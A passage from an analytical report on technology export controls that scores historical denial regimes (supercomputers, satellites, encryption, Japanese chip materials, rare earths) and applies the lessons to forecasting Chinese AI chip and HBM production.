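The cost of inspections is another check. After 1997 Congress required an official to visit every fast computer sold to the countries of concern. Reinsch complained that a six-week trip to inspect 20 of them cost $30,000 to $40,000. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700 visits, which at that rate would have cost $1.1 million to $1.4 million in travel. That isn't prohibitive, but China had refused inspections until 1998 and still denied access to some advanced machines, and a visit mostly confirmed where a computer was, not how it was used.

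### How good was the forecast?

In 1998 Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It had become hard to name an extremely important task that a hostile country was likely to attempt and that a computer whose export could be controlled would make much easier.

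When it released the new study, the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, said the 1995 study's predictions had proved correct. The bureau said the earlier study had predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The study had actually said 7,500, so the bureau judged the forecast too generously.

Forecasts of lost control are also hard to score when they influence the rules, because they can help bring about what they predict. The 1995 study was much of the basis for that year's looser rules, and the 1998 study for the looser rules of 1999. Once China could legally buy a 5,000-MTOPS computer, finding one there no longer showed that governments were unable to keep it out.

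The speed of ordinary computers is a better check, because Washington didn't set it. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an office computer could exceed the 1996 limit for Chinese civilian buyers. The study was right about the direction but probably too cautious about the pace, because of something it had deliberately left out.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work together on one job over a network. Goodman and colleagues accepted that nobody could control clusters, since all the parts were on general sale and some of the software was free. They left clusters out of the lower bound because 1995 networks had a tenth to a hundredth of the performance of the connections inside a supercomputer.

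Suppose a job takes one computer 160 seconds, and 16 computers split it evenly, working 10 seconds each. They must also exchange data, which takes 0.1 seconds inside a supercomputer and 10 seconds in a cluster, whose network is a hundred times slower. The supercomputer finishes in 10.1 seconds and the cluster in 20, which is tolerable. If the job needs ten times as much exchange, the supercomputer takes 11 seconds and the cluster 110, not much better than the 160 seconds one computer needs. These numbers are invented, but they show why clusters did well at tasks such as image analysis and badly at weather forecasting.

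Slow networks had limited clusters of computers, but networks improved. In December 2000 GAO's *Export Controls* reported that people had clustered uncontrolled computers to reach 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. GAO called the system of controlling individual computers ineffective. An observer in 1995 could have predicted the growth of clustering by tracking the price and speed of network equipment, which Goodman and colleagues had recommended studying.

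The US government considered restricting fast network equipment instead, but American companies told GAO that only the most advanced kinds could be controlled. The 2022 AI chip rule revived the idea with a test of how fast chips exchange data, which Nvidia soon avoided with the H800.

By 2005 the government had adopted much of the Stanford approach. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *High Performance Computers* (2005) stated that a good limit should be just above what risky buyers could obtain from non-American sources, taking clusters into account. The limit still existed, but it blocked very little. In fiscal year 2004 the department approved eight licences for computers, worth $39.3 million, out of about $40 billion in computer exports.

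### Intel's refusal and the Sunway TaihuLight

American leverage had moved from the computer to its processor. Goodman and colleagues noted in 1995 that builders of parallel computers around the world relied on commercial processors, most of them from American companies or their licensees. The main exception was the British firm INMOS's transputer, then the most popular choice in Chinese projects. In 2013 China's Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, became the fastest computer on the TOP500, a twice-yearly world ranking. It ran on 80,000 Intel processors, and its owners planned to install newer ones in 2015.

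Washington refused Intel an export licence. In February 2015 BIS added three supercomputing centres and the military university that had built Tianhe-2 to its Entity List, citing their work on nuclear explosives. The refusal became widely known that April. Fourteen months later a different Chinese computer, the Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place in the TOP500 ranking with 40,960 processors designed in China.

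China would almost certainly have built TaihuLight without the refusal, since a new processor takes several years to design and an earlier Sunway machine had used a Chinese processor in 2011. TaihuLight is therefore weak evidence for the common conclusion that the refusal backfired. Tianhe-2, the actual target, is better evidence of what the refusal did. Its builders kept Intel's main processors but replaced some of the other Intel chips with their own design, and they finished the upgrade around the start of 2018, more than two years late.

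TaihuLight was also less impressive than its rank.

| Test | Tianhe-2 | TaihuLight |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack, which decides the ranking | 33.9 petaflops | 93.0 petaflops |
| HPCG, which depends more on memory | 0.58 petaflops | 0.37 petaflops |

Linpack solves a large set of equations while keeping every processor busy and moving relatively little data. HPCG spends much more of its time fetching numbers from memory, as many scientific programs do. TaihuLight was almost three times as fast on Linpack and a third slower on HPCG, because its designers had paired fast processors with slow memory. Chinese scientists still used it to win the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, in 2016 for a simulation of the atmosphere and in 2017 for a simulation of an earthquake.

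The same ranking contained a better measure of independence, the maker of each computer's processors. In June 2016 China had 167 of the 500 computers on the list, more than the United States for the first time. But 455 of the 500, or 91 per cent, used Intel processors. Only 45 did not, so at least 122 of China's 167 must have used them, and Chinese buyers who could choose were still choosing American chips.

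TaihuLight showed that China could build one very fast computer without American processors, but it was a false alarm as a sign that China no longer needed them. The Sunway processors served state laboratories and never became a common choice in commercial data centres. In April 2021 BIS put several Chinese processor designers on the Entity List, and TSMC stopped taking new orders from one of them, Phytium. Phytium designed its processors in China, but TSMC made them in a Taiwanese factory that depended on American tools.

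The ranking then became less useful. Outside researchers believe that China had two faster supercomputers running by 2021, but their operators did not submit results. An observer who relied on the list would have thought Chinese progress had stalled just as American controls were tightening.

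## What happened with satellites, encryption, chip materials and rare earths

Analysts have misread other denial regimes by measuring the wrong thing. After 1999, many people took American satellite makers' lost sales as proof that the controls had failed, although China still couldn't buy most Western satellites. After 2010, many judged China's hold on rare earths by the number of mines opening elsewhere and paid little attention to who refined the ore.

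### American satellites after 1999

In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a communications satellite built by the American company Loral. Engineers from Loral and from Hughes, which had lost a satellite on a Chinese rocket a year earlier, allegedly helped the Chinese launch company find the causes. Members of Congress feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles. From 1999 a new law put commercial satellites and their parts back on the US Munitions List, which falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These rules apply to a part even after it leaves the United States, so a European company needed American permission to launch a satellite from China if it contained even one controlled American component. Sanctions over weapons proliferation then banned satellite exports to China from September 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's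 *China*, a chronology for Congress.

The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) describes the United States as the only space-faring nation that treated all commercial satellites as weapons. Foreign buyers could avoid U.S. export paperwork by going to a European supplier, and the American share of the world market fell.

| Source | US share before the change | US share after |
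|---|---|---|
| BIS | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) |
| The Space Review | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% |
| CNAS | About 75% (before the 1998 rules) | Under half (2012) |
| Hoffner | – | 69% (2013) |

The first row is from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), which repeats it from a 2007 study. The next two are from The Space Review, an online magazine, and CNAS. The last is from Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020), a CSIS commentary. The reported share rises from under half in 2012 to 69 per cent in 2013, so the sources probably count different satellites.

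American companies also reported losing sales. The 2007 study estimated lost foreign sales at $588 million a year between 2003 and 2006, and Hoffner notes that the four-year total equalled about 17 per cent of the industry's foreign sales. In the later survey, 35 per cent of the 995 organisations that used the export control system said they had lost sales, worth between $988 million and $2 billion over 2009–2012. BIS calculated that range by adding up the lower and upper ends of the brackets that companies ticked. The companies wanted looser rules, and BIS stood to take over the licensing of satellites from the State Department, so both had reason to present the losses as large.

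Hoffner doubts that the controls caused most of the fall. Satellite makers' revenue is counted in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order, so the low share of 2002–2005 mostly reflects orders from around the time the telecoms bubble burst. But European makers suffered too, so the end of the bubble explains the fall in orders better than the fall in the American share. A stronger argument is that the starting years were unusual, because the American operator Iridium launched 88 satellites between 1997 and 1999, which probably inflated the share that later studies used as the normal level. The recovery by 2013, under the same controls, also suggests they were not the main cause.

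Lost sales don't show what China could buy. For several years, China seemed able to buy a lot. The French company Alcatel Space began marketing satellites without ITAR-controlled parts in 2002, and a Chinese rocket launched the first in April 2005. The Space Review reported that Chinese operators had stopped buying satellites subject to US rules and were buying European ones.

Many of these "ITAR-free" satellites contained controlled American parts. The State Department began investigating in 2008. In August 2012 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, announced that American suppliers had been wrongly classifying controlled parts as ordinary commercial goods since about 2000, according to SpaceNews, a trade publication. Thales had already dropped the product line. China had therefore received controlled American technology inside European satellites, so what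 looked like substitution was at least partly leakage, as with the TSMC processors in Huawei's Ascend chips. The leakage stopped once Washington enforced the rules. The investigation took four years, partly because Thales invoked a French law to withhold its design data, according to the Export Law Blog's *U.S. Threatens Thales Alenia Space over "ITAR-Free" Satellite*.

The controls also stopped China from buying a complete European constellation of imaging satellites, because the satellites contained American technology. China instead bought high-resolution images from companies in Europe, Canada, India and even the United States, much as Chinese AI companies later rented chips they couldn't import. It also built its own satellites. The Departments of Defense and State counted 15 Chinese launches in 2010, one more than the United States made, and nine new remote-sensing satellites. They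 reported that China relied heavily on copying foreign designs, but copying still reduced what it lost by being denied the originals.

Congress passed a defence law for 2013 that let the president loosen the rules, and most commercial satellites moved to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. The change mainly helped allies. A foreign satellite could now contain up to 25 per cent American parts by value and go to most countries without a further US licence, but for China the limit was zero. Kevin Wolf, who had signed the new rules, called the result "effectively a complete embargo" on China (Wolf, 2019, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*).

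The fall in market share came roughly ten years before the rules were loosened for allies. It was a false alarm as a forecast that China would be able to buy Western satellites freely, at least up to Wolf's testimony in 2019. Lost sales could still have weakened the denial regime, because Washington would have had no legal claim over European satellites if their makers had removed American parts from all of them. But Wolf, who advised such companies as a lawyer, said they generally left out American parts only when they planned to deal with China. Similarly, Nvidia's lost revenue is not evidence that foreign chipmakers are dropping American tools.

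### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possibilities an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many as a 40-bit one. In the early 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a munition and readily allowed exports only of products with 40-bit keys. In 1996 it raised the limit to 56 bits for companies that promised to add key recovery, which lets a third party obtain a spare key.

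The encryption controls differed from the others because they covered almost every foreign buyer, including allies. They also had a domestic purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, Washington placed no limits on encryption at home but expected export rules to shape what Americans used, since few companies wanted to make separate domestic and export versions of a product.

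The most popular measure of the controls' failure was a count of foreign encryption products. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began counting in 1993 and had found 656 products from 29 countries by December 1997. About a year and a half later, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, 1999) updated the survey by searching the web and asking on mailing lists, and found 805 products from 35 countries.

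The count exaggerated how much strong encryption was on offer. Only 167 of the 805 products definitely used one of the stronger methods the survey looked for. Many others used the Data Encryption Standard. A civil-liberties group had cracked its 56-bit key in 1998 in under three days with a purpose-built machine. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. A list of products also can't show how many people used them. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were weaker than advertised. Those two agencies administered the controls, so they had an interest in defending them.

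The German company Brokat was better evidence, because banks chose it for stronger encryption than US controls allowed in the export versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers. It won half of Europe's internet banking market. Encryption made up no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had also cost American firms sales of other software.

The US government announced in September 1999 that it would simplify its encryption export rules, and it published the new rules on 14 January 2000. It still reviewed encryption products before sale, required reports afterwards and kept the right to examine strong encryption going to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

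By then the controls had long ceased to stop anyone determined to have strong encryption, since Phil Zimmermann's program PGP had been spreading over the internet since 1991. But they still affected ordinary users. Most people, even in the United States, used the international version of Netscape's browser, which was limited to 40-bit encryption, because the domestic version took more effort to get. Washington had lost its leverage over careful users nine years before the rules changed, but it kept much of its leverage over everyone else until the end. An analyst who counted only the available encryption products would have missed this difference, which showed up in the strength of the encryption in ordinary people's browsers.

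The 1999 survey appeared three months before the announcement, so on its own it gave almost no warning. George Washington University, where Hoffman worked, says on its page for the *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* that the survey arguably led to the change. If so, it is as hard to score as the Stanford computer studies. American software companies, online shops and academics who sued the government over the controls were also pressing for the change, so nobody can isolate the survey's effect.

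Encryption software also spreads more easily than chips, because anyone can copy it for free once it is online, whereas a smuggler has to buy and move every Nvidia B300. The history of encryption is therefore a better guide to the training methods that DeepSeek and others publish than to Nvidia's chips.

### Japan's controls on chip materials for South Korea

On 4 July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; photoresist for EUV lithography, a light-sensitive coating; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible screens. In August Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations. Tokyo cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls, but Seoul called the measures retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for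 wartime forced labour.

The measures looked dangerous because these cheap materials were essential to a huge industry. In 2018 South Korea imported about $67 million of hydrogen fluoride from Japan and exported about $127 billion of chips, so the chemical cost roughly 0.05 per cent of the value of those exports. The effect was immediate. According to trade statistics, Japan exported no hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in August 2019.

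South Korean companies quickly replaced much of the hydrogen fluoride they had bought from Japan. LG Display switched to a domestic supply for its screens in autumn 2019, and SK Materials began mass-producing high-purity hydrogen fluoride gas in June 2020. Photoresist was much harder to replace, judging by Japan's share of South Korea's imports.

| Material | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42% | 8% |
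| Photoresist | 93% | 77% |
| Simple average | 68% | 43% |

The average drops by about 25 percentage points, but neither material's drop is close to that. Hydrogen fluoride is a simple compound that is hard to purify. South Korean firms already had some experience purifying it, and a chipmaker can test a new supply within months. A photoresist is a secret mixture that its maker adjusts to one customer's machines and process. Changing it can lower the yield of a whole factory, so a chipmaker tests a new one for a long time and on only a few layers at first. Japan therefore lost most of its leverage over hydrogen fluoride but kept most of its leverage over photoresist.

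Both figures need some correction. Japan never banned the exports, approved the first photoresist shipment within about a month and eased the rule for regular photoresist customers that December. South Korean chipmakers therefore had less reason to hurry to replace Japanese photoresist than Japanese hydrogen fluoride, so some of the gap between the two reflects Japanese policy rather than chemistry. Import statistics also record where a product was made, not who owns the factory. South Korea bought more photoresist from Belgium after 2019, but the Japanese company JSR part-owned a photoresist plant there. Those purchases lowered Japan's share in the import statistics but left South Korea dependent on a Japanese firm.

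Samsung and SK Hynix relied on stocks, licences and substitutes, and neither is known to have stopped a production line for lack of the materials. Japan lifted the licence requirement in March 2023, after the Japanese and South Korean leaders met and Seoul agreed to withdraw its complaint at the World Trade Organization. Japan's reason was diplomatic and would have been the same if no South Korean company had made any hydrogen fluoride.

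Trade data showed the collapse of Japanese hydrogen fluoride sales within two months, and a South Korean alternative was in mass production within a year, so the lead time was short. No comparable signal appeared for photoresist before the controls ended. China's progress in replacing foreign chipmaking tools is also uneven.

### China's rare-earth quotas of 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals that are hard to separate because their chemistry is similar. The strongest permanent magnets contain several of them, mainly neodymium and praseodymium, and adding dysprosium or terbium helps these magnets stay strong when hot. In 2010 China mined about 97 per cent of the world's supply and cut its export quota by about 40 per cent, to roughly 30,000 tonnes. That September, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands, traders reported that shipments to Japan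 had stopped. Beijing denied an embargo, and scholars who later examined Japanese import records disagreed about whether there had been one.

The price of a kilogram of neodymium oxide rose from about $20 in 2009 to more than $300 in mid-2011, and that of dysprosium oxide rose from just over $100 to more than $2,000. High prices financed new supply. Lynas, with Japanese loans, opened a mine in Australia and a refinery in Malaysia, and Molycorp restarted the Mountain Pass mine in California. Buyers also learned to use less. Japan's total demand for rare earths fell to 30 per cent below its 2010 level, according to the International Energy Agency, which credits policies that the Japanese government drew up with industry.

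By the end of 2012, neodymium oxide cost less than $100 a kilogram. Foreign buyers were using little more than half of China's export quota, though smugglers also met some of their demand. Price and quantity had both fallen, which points to buyers moving to substitutes. The World Trade Organization ruled against the quotas in 2014, and China abolished them in January 2015.

Many observers concluded that China had lost its leverage. In a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, the political scientist Eugene Gholz argued that markets had adapted and that China's power over its customers was limited. This was a reasonable view at the time, and it would have been largely accurate as a forecast to 2015. New mines had opened, prices had fallen and no major industry had stopped.

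But the price collapse also hurt the companies that were supposed to replace Chinese suppliers. Molycorp went bankrupt in June 2015, and when Mountain Pass reopened under new owners, it sent its ore concentrate to China for refining. Falling prices were a sign that China was losing leverage while rival mines were growing, but they helped China regain it once those mines couldn't make money. An analyst who sees the price of smuggled Nvidia chips fall should similarly ask whether Chinese chipmakers can survive at the lower price.

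### The same materials in 2025

In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, as well as compounds and magnets containing them. Shipments fell sharply in April and May. Carmakers in the United States and Europe struggled to get magnets, and some cut production or temporarily closed factories. Some of the fall may have been due to a backlog of applications rather than refusals, because China did grant licences and exports recovered over the following months.

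China's magnet controls worked within weeks, so the earlier judgement that it had lost its leverage was a false alarm that had lasted more than a decade. Officials disagree about whether China also gained access to the H20 chip because of the magnets, but magnets would hardly have come up in the trade talks if its leverage had ended in 2015.

The earlier indicators had mostly tracked mining. China's share of mined output of the rare earths used in magnets had fallen from about 97 per cent to 60 per cent. But the IEA finds that China's share of the most widely used strong magnets rose from about half in 2005 to 94 per cent in 2024.

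| Stage | China's share of world output, 2024 | Share of 2035 demand outside China that existing sites there could meet, with planned expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | About 50% |
| Refining | 91% | About 25% |
| Magnet making | 94% | Well below 20% |

A carmaker buys magnets, so it depends on the stage where supply is most concentrated. An extra mine in Australia does little for the carmaker if the ore has to go to China for processing. Most of the new supply after 2010 was of lighter rare earths, whereas the 2025 controls covered heavier ones. Lynas produced its first separated dysprosium in Malaysia only in May 2025, a month after the controls began.

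Price would again have been a poor guide to the damage. In its 2026 critical minerals outlook, the IEA reports that dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, but calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1 per cent. On that basis, a fivefold price would add about 0.2 per cent, or $80 on a $40,000 car, which almost any carmaker would pay to keep a factory open. The harm came from undelivered magnets, so delivery times and factory closures measured leverage better than the price premium did. The premium on AI chips is more informative because the chips are a large part of the cost of a data centre.

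In October 2025 China went further, adding five elements and some processing equipment to its list. It also claimed the right to license foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips made using its technology. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. The figure is the value of all production that uses these materials, not a forecast of losses. The agency also runs a programme encouraging countries to diversify their supply.

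China suspended the October measures in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, says Beijing has extended the pause to 10 January 2027, when the US pause on its rule for subsidiaries of blacklisted firms also ends. The April 2025 licences remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a brief on a newsletter site.

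New refining projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia slightly reduced China's dominance in 2025. However, *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, describes refining capacity outside China as relatively small. Plants elsewhere cost more to build and run. Only one company outside China sells the equipment for an important step in making heat-resistant magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

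Countries outside China could easily repeat the mistake of the 2010s, because their mining is still ahead of their refining and magnet making. By 2035, their existing and announced refineries could handle about two-thirds of the ore that their mines expect to produce, and their magnet factories only a third. The IEA calculates that to meet their own needs by then, these countries would have to double their mining capacity beyond the expansions already planned, quadruple refining and increase magnet making sixfold.

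## Scoring the indicators and building a forecast

Rare earths are one of seven denial episodes whose outcomes we now know, at least roughly. The table scores five indicators on all seven. Two episodes ended differently for different products or users, so each has two rows.

"Hit" means the indicator signalled a loss of leverage and the leverage was then lost. Each hit is given with the years of warning the indicator provided. "Miss" means leverage was lost without a signal. "Quiet" means the indicator gave no signal and the leverage lasted. A dash means nobody recorded a usable reading.

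| Episode | Leverage | Scarcest input in volume production outside the controls | Smuggled quantity | Price | First substitute appears | Controlling state's market share falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computers, to 1991 | Lasted | Quiet | False alarm | – | False alarm | – |
| Fast computers, 1990s | Lost by about 1997 | Miss | – | – | Hit, 5 years | Miss |
| Processors for Chinese supercomputers, 2015 | Lasted | Quiet | – | – | False alarm | Quiet |
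| Satellites, from 1999 | Lasted | Quiet | – | – | False alarm | False alarm |
| Encryption, careful users | Lost in 1991 | – | – | – | Hit, no warning | Miss |
| Encryption, ordinary users | Lasted to 2000 | – | – | – | False alarm | Quiet |
| Hydrogen fluoride for South Korea, 2019 | Lost in 2020 | Hit, no warning | – | – | Hit, under a year | Hit, under a year |
| Photoresist for South Korea, 2019 | Lasted | Quiet | – | – | – | Quiet |
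| Rare earths, from 2010 | Lasted | Quiet | – | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |

The first substitutes were the Soviet copies of IBM machines, India's Param, China's TaihuLight, the "ITAR-free" satellite, the encryption program PGP, LG Display's new supply of hydrogen fluoride and the mines that opened after 2010. No episode has a usable record of engineers changing employers, so the table has no column for that indicator.

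| Indicator | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Quiet | No data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume production of the scarcest input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Smuggled quantity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Price | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| First substitute | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Market share | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A first substitute appeared in every row that has data, whether or not the leverage lasted, so its appearance doesn't help distinguish regimes that are losing their leverage from those that are keeping it. Market share did no better than chance. It signalled one of the three losses and gave false alarms in two of the five cases where the leverage lasted.

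Volume production of the scarcest input scores best because it never gave a false alarm. It clearly beats a single prototype in this sample. The sample is too small to tell whether it also beats smuggled quantities or prices, because each of those indicators has only one reading, and both readings were wrong.

Volume production might be a more reliable indicator than prototypes or prices. Most attempts at substitution fail between the first working sample and the millionth, because of yield, cost or a lack of buyers, and volume production comes after that stage. A government can pay for one impressive machine, but faking a year of deliveries is expensive. Prices move with both demand and enforcement, so the same price can occur whether the regime is losing its leverage or keeping it.

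The indicator has two weaknesses. It gave no warning for hydrogen fluoride, because the leverage was more or less lost as soon as mass production began in South Korea. It should give more warning for AI chips, since a new memory line takes a year or more to affect the supply of finished chips. The indicator also missed the leakage of fast American computers to China and Russia in the 1990s, which nobody could track. An analyst who watches only Chinese production will not see leverage lost this way.

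Seven cases prove very little. They are well known because something surprising happened, and few people write histories of controls that quietly worked or quietly lapsed. Hindsight also favors the best-scoring indicator. In 2014 most observers of rare earths were counting mines, and we know to look at magnets because of what happened in 2025. Even an indicator that gives false alarms 45 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of giving none in five cases. Many cells are also open to dispute. Soviet factories delivered their IBM copies to ordinary customers for years, and counting that as volume production would add a false alarm to the best indicator's column.

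### Forecasts of Chinese chips that can now be checked

The current regime offers another test of the prototype signal. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. Two weeks later, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) declared in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that US sanctions had failed. They had heard that SMIC's defect density was about 0.14 per square centimetre, and calculated that 30,000 wafers a month at a 50 per cent yield would produce over 10 million H100-sized processors a year. They also expected SMIC to make a true 5-nanometre chip in 2025 or 2026, with large AI chips soon afterwards.

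The forecast for the phone chip was good. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Huawei announces 5nm*, found that Huawei had reached 5 nanometres about a quarter earlier than he had predicted in 2023. SMIC's process has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, somewhat fewer than the 130 million described as possible in the 2023 report.

The conclusion about the controls was wrong. Two years later, SemiAnalysis itself described SMIC's yields on large dies as poor, named memory as the bottleneck and judged that the controls had been effective (Patel and colleagues). The 2023 forecast did assume that the rules would stay the same, though, and BIS tightened them the following month and restricted HBM at the end of 2024. An analyst can't tell from a prototype which input will be scarcest after the controlling state responds to it.

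Forecasts of Huawei's output in 2025 are easier to score. IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped that year, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That count is close to the production estimates from SemiAnalysis and Epoch.

| Forecaster | Forecast for 2025 | Forecast ÷ IDC's count |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS | At most 200,000 | 0.25 |
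| Mizuho, a Japanese bank | Over 700,000 | 0.86 |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | Over 800,000 | 0.99 |
| SemiAnalysis, in September | 805,000 | 0.99 |
| Nvidia | 1 million | 1.23 |

Kessler's figure comes from Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, Mizuho's from Saleem, in *Mizuho*, and the newspaper's from TrendForce. The Wire China, a business magazine, saw the report in which Nvidia gave the US government its estimate while lobbying for permission to sell. SemiAnalysis had the easiest estimate to make because two-thirds of the year was already over.

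The government and Nvidia both erred in the direction that suited them, but the government's error was much larger. Kessler may have meant only the chips China could make by itself. In that case his number was less wrong than it looks, because Huawei built most of its 2025 chips with foreign processors or memory. Nvidia's number was close, but the company wrongly concluded from it that Huawei had the flexibility to "satisfy global AI chip demand". Epoch found that Huawei made 6 per cent of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, and half that share measured by performance. Nvidia took its figures from outside firms, including SemiAnalysis and Bernstein, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

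The Council on Foreign Relations handled its uncertainty better. Its December 2025 paper called 800,000 chips a "very aggressive" assumption for Huawei's output and double the highest public estimate, although *The Wall Street Journal* had reported 800,000 in the spring. Huawei did make about that many, but the paper's conclusion still held because it was already based on that number.

For 2026, SemiAnalysis underestimated Huawei's total because it ruled out chips with slower memory. Its forecast for Chinese HBM has held up better. It expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch now estimates enough for 240,000.

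Another forecast comes due within months. In April DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* predicted that Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136 per cent. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, but IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese chips that year. DIGITIMES evidently uses a narrower definition, so IDC's 2026 total can't show whether the forecast was right.

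The Brier score measures a probability forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Metaculus (2024), a public forecasting site, asked whether any Chinese company would place a big order for American or allied AI chips before 2027. The 29 people who answered settled on 50 per cent and the answer was yes, so they scored (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25.

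Suppose Kessler had given a 5 per cent chance that Huawei would ship more than 500,000 chips in 2025, and Nvidia had given 95 per cent. Kessler would have scored 0.90 and Nvidia 0.0025. Neither stated a probability, so both can easily explain the result afterwards.

It's also unclear whose probabilities deserve the most weight. RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* compared a crowd of forecasters with a panel of experts who used the Delphi method, in which people make estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. The experts were slightly more accurate, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), presumably on the questions about 2026, since the ones about 2030 are still open. Anyone who says no to a breakthrough within a few months will usually be right, so accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of skill.

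### Combining readings

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal should move a forecast:

likelihood ratio = chance of the signal if leverage is going ÷ chance of the signal if it is lasting

If a signal appears in 50 per cent of regimes that are losing their leverage and 20 per cent of those that aren't, its likelihood ratio is 2.5. To update the probability p that a regime is losing its leverage, the analyst converts p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back into a probability, which stays the same if the ratio is 1.

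The historical table gives only a rough idea of the right ratio for volume production. One hit in two losses and no false alarms in five survivals would make the ratio infinite, which is not credible. Statisticians often add half a case to each count when samples are this small, which gives 6. If the Soviet copies count as a false alarm, the ratio drops to 2. A choice of 2.5 is therefore only mildly cautious.

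The example below is illustrative.

| Step | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 0.18 | 15% |
| After an indicator with a ratio of 2.5 | 0.44 | 31% |
| After a second indicator with a ratio of 2, if independent | 0.88 | 47% |
| After the second indicator instead, if overlap cuts its ratio to 1.3 | 0.57 | 36% |

Two signals often have the same cause, in which case the second adds less evidence than it would alone. For example, the second signal might appear in 60 per cent of regimes that are losing leverage and 30 per cent of the others, a ratio of 2. Among regimes that already show the first signal, it might appear in 78 and 60 per cent, a ratio of only 1.3. The yield and output of Chinese HBM overlap in this way, since a factory with better yields makes more memory from the same wafers. Any two forecasts that start from SemiAnalysis's wafer counts also overlap.

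The absence of a signal is also evidence. With the 50 and 20 per cent above, the likelihood ratio when no signal appears is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.6, which would lower a forecast of 15 per cent to about 10 per cent.

### A forecast for 2028

The question about irreversible erosion suits this method best among the outcome questions for AI chips. The question is whether chips with a Chinese processor and Chinese HBM will supply at least half of the computing power that Chinese firms add in 2028, and at least a tenth as much as the United States adds.

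The second condition is very hard to meet. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. If about 70 per cent goes to the United States, as in recent years, a tenth of American additions is at least 7 million. Epoch's central estimate for Huawei with Chinese memory is about 1 million, and other Chinese designers might raise the Chinese total to 1.5 million. Chinese output would have to be nearly five times that total to meet the condition. Even at the low end of Epoch's range for Nvidia and the high end for Huawei, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei does with Chinese memory.

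However, the head of BIS was wrong by a factor of four about Huawei's output in the same year. A starting probability of 5 per cent seems reasonable, with a range of 2 to 10 per cent. The ratios below are judgements, and rows that repeat evidence used elsewhere get a ratio of 1.

| Indicator | Present reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Volume production of Chinese HBM | None in late November | 0.5–0.8 |
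| Yield of Chinese HBM | 20–30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix | 1 |
| First substitute | Several chip designers have CXMT's HBM3E samples | 1 |
| Chinese share of AI chips bought | At least 47% of units in early 2026 | 1–1.2 |
| Smuggled quantity | About a third of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025 | 1 |
| Price | B300 servers at 5 to 6 times the US price, Ascends up 20–50% | 0.8–1 |
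| Engineers and machines | First five Chinese immersion machines in testing | 1–1.2 |
| Gaps with the United States | 6 to 9 times in computing power, 3 to 9 months in models | 1 |

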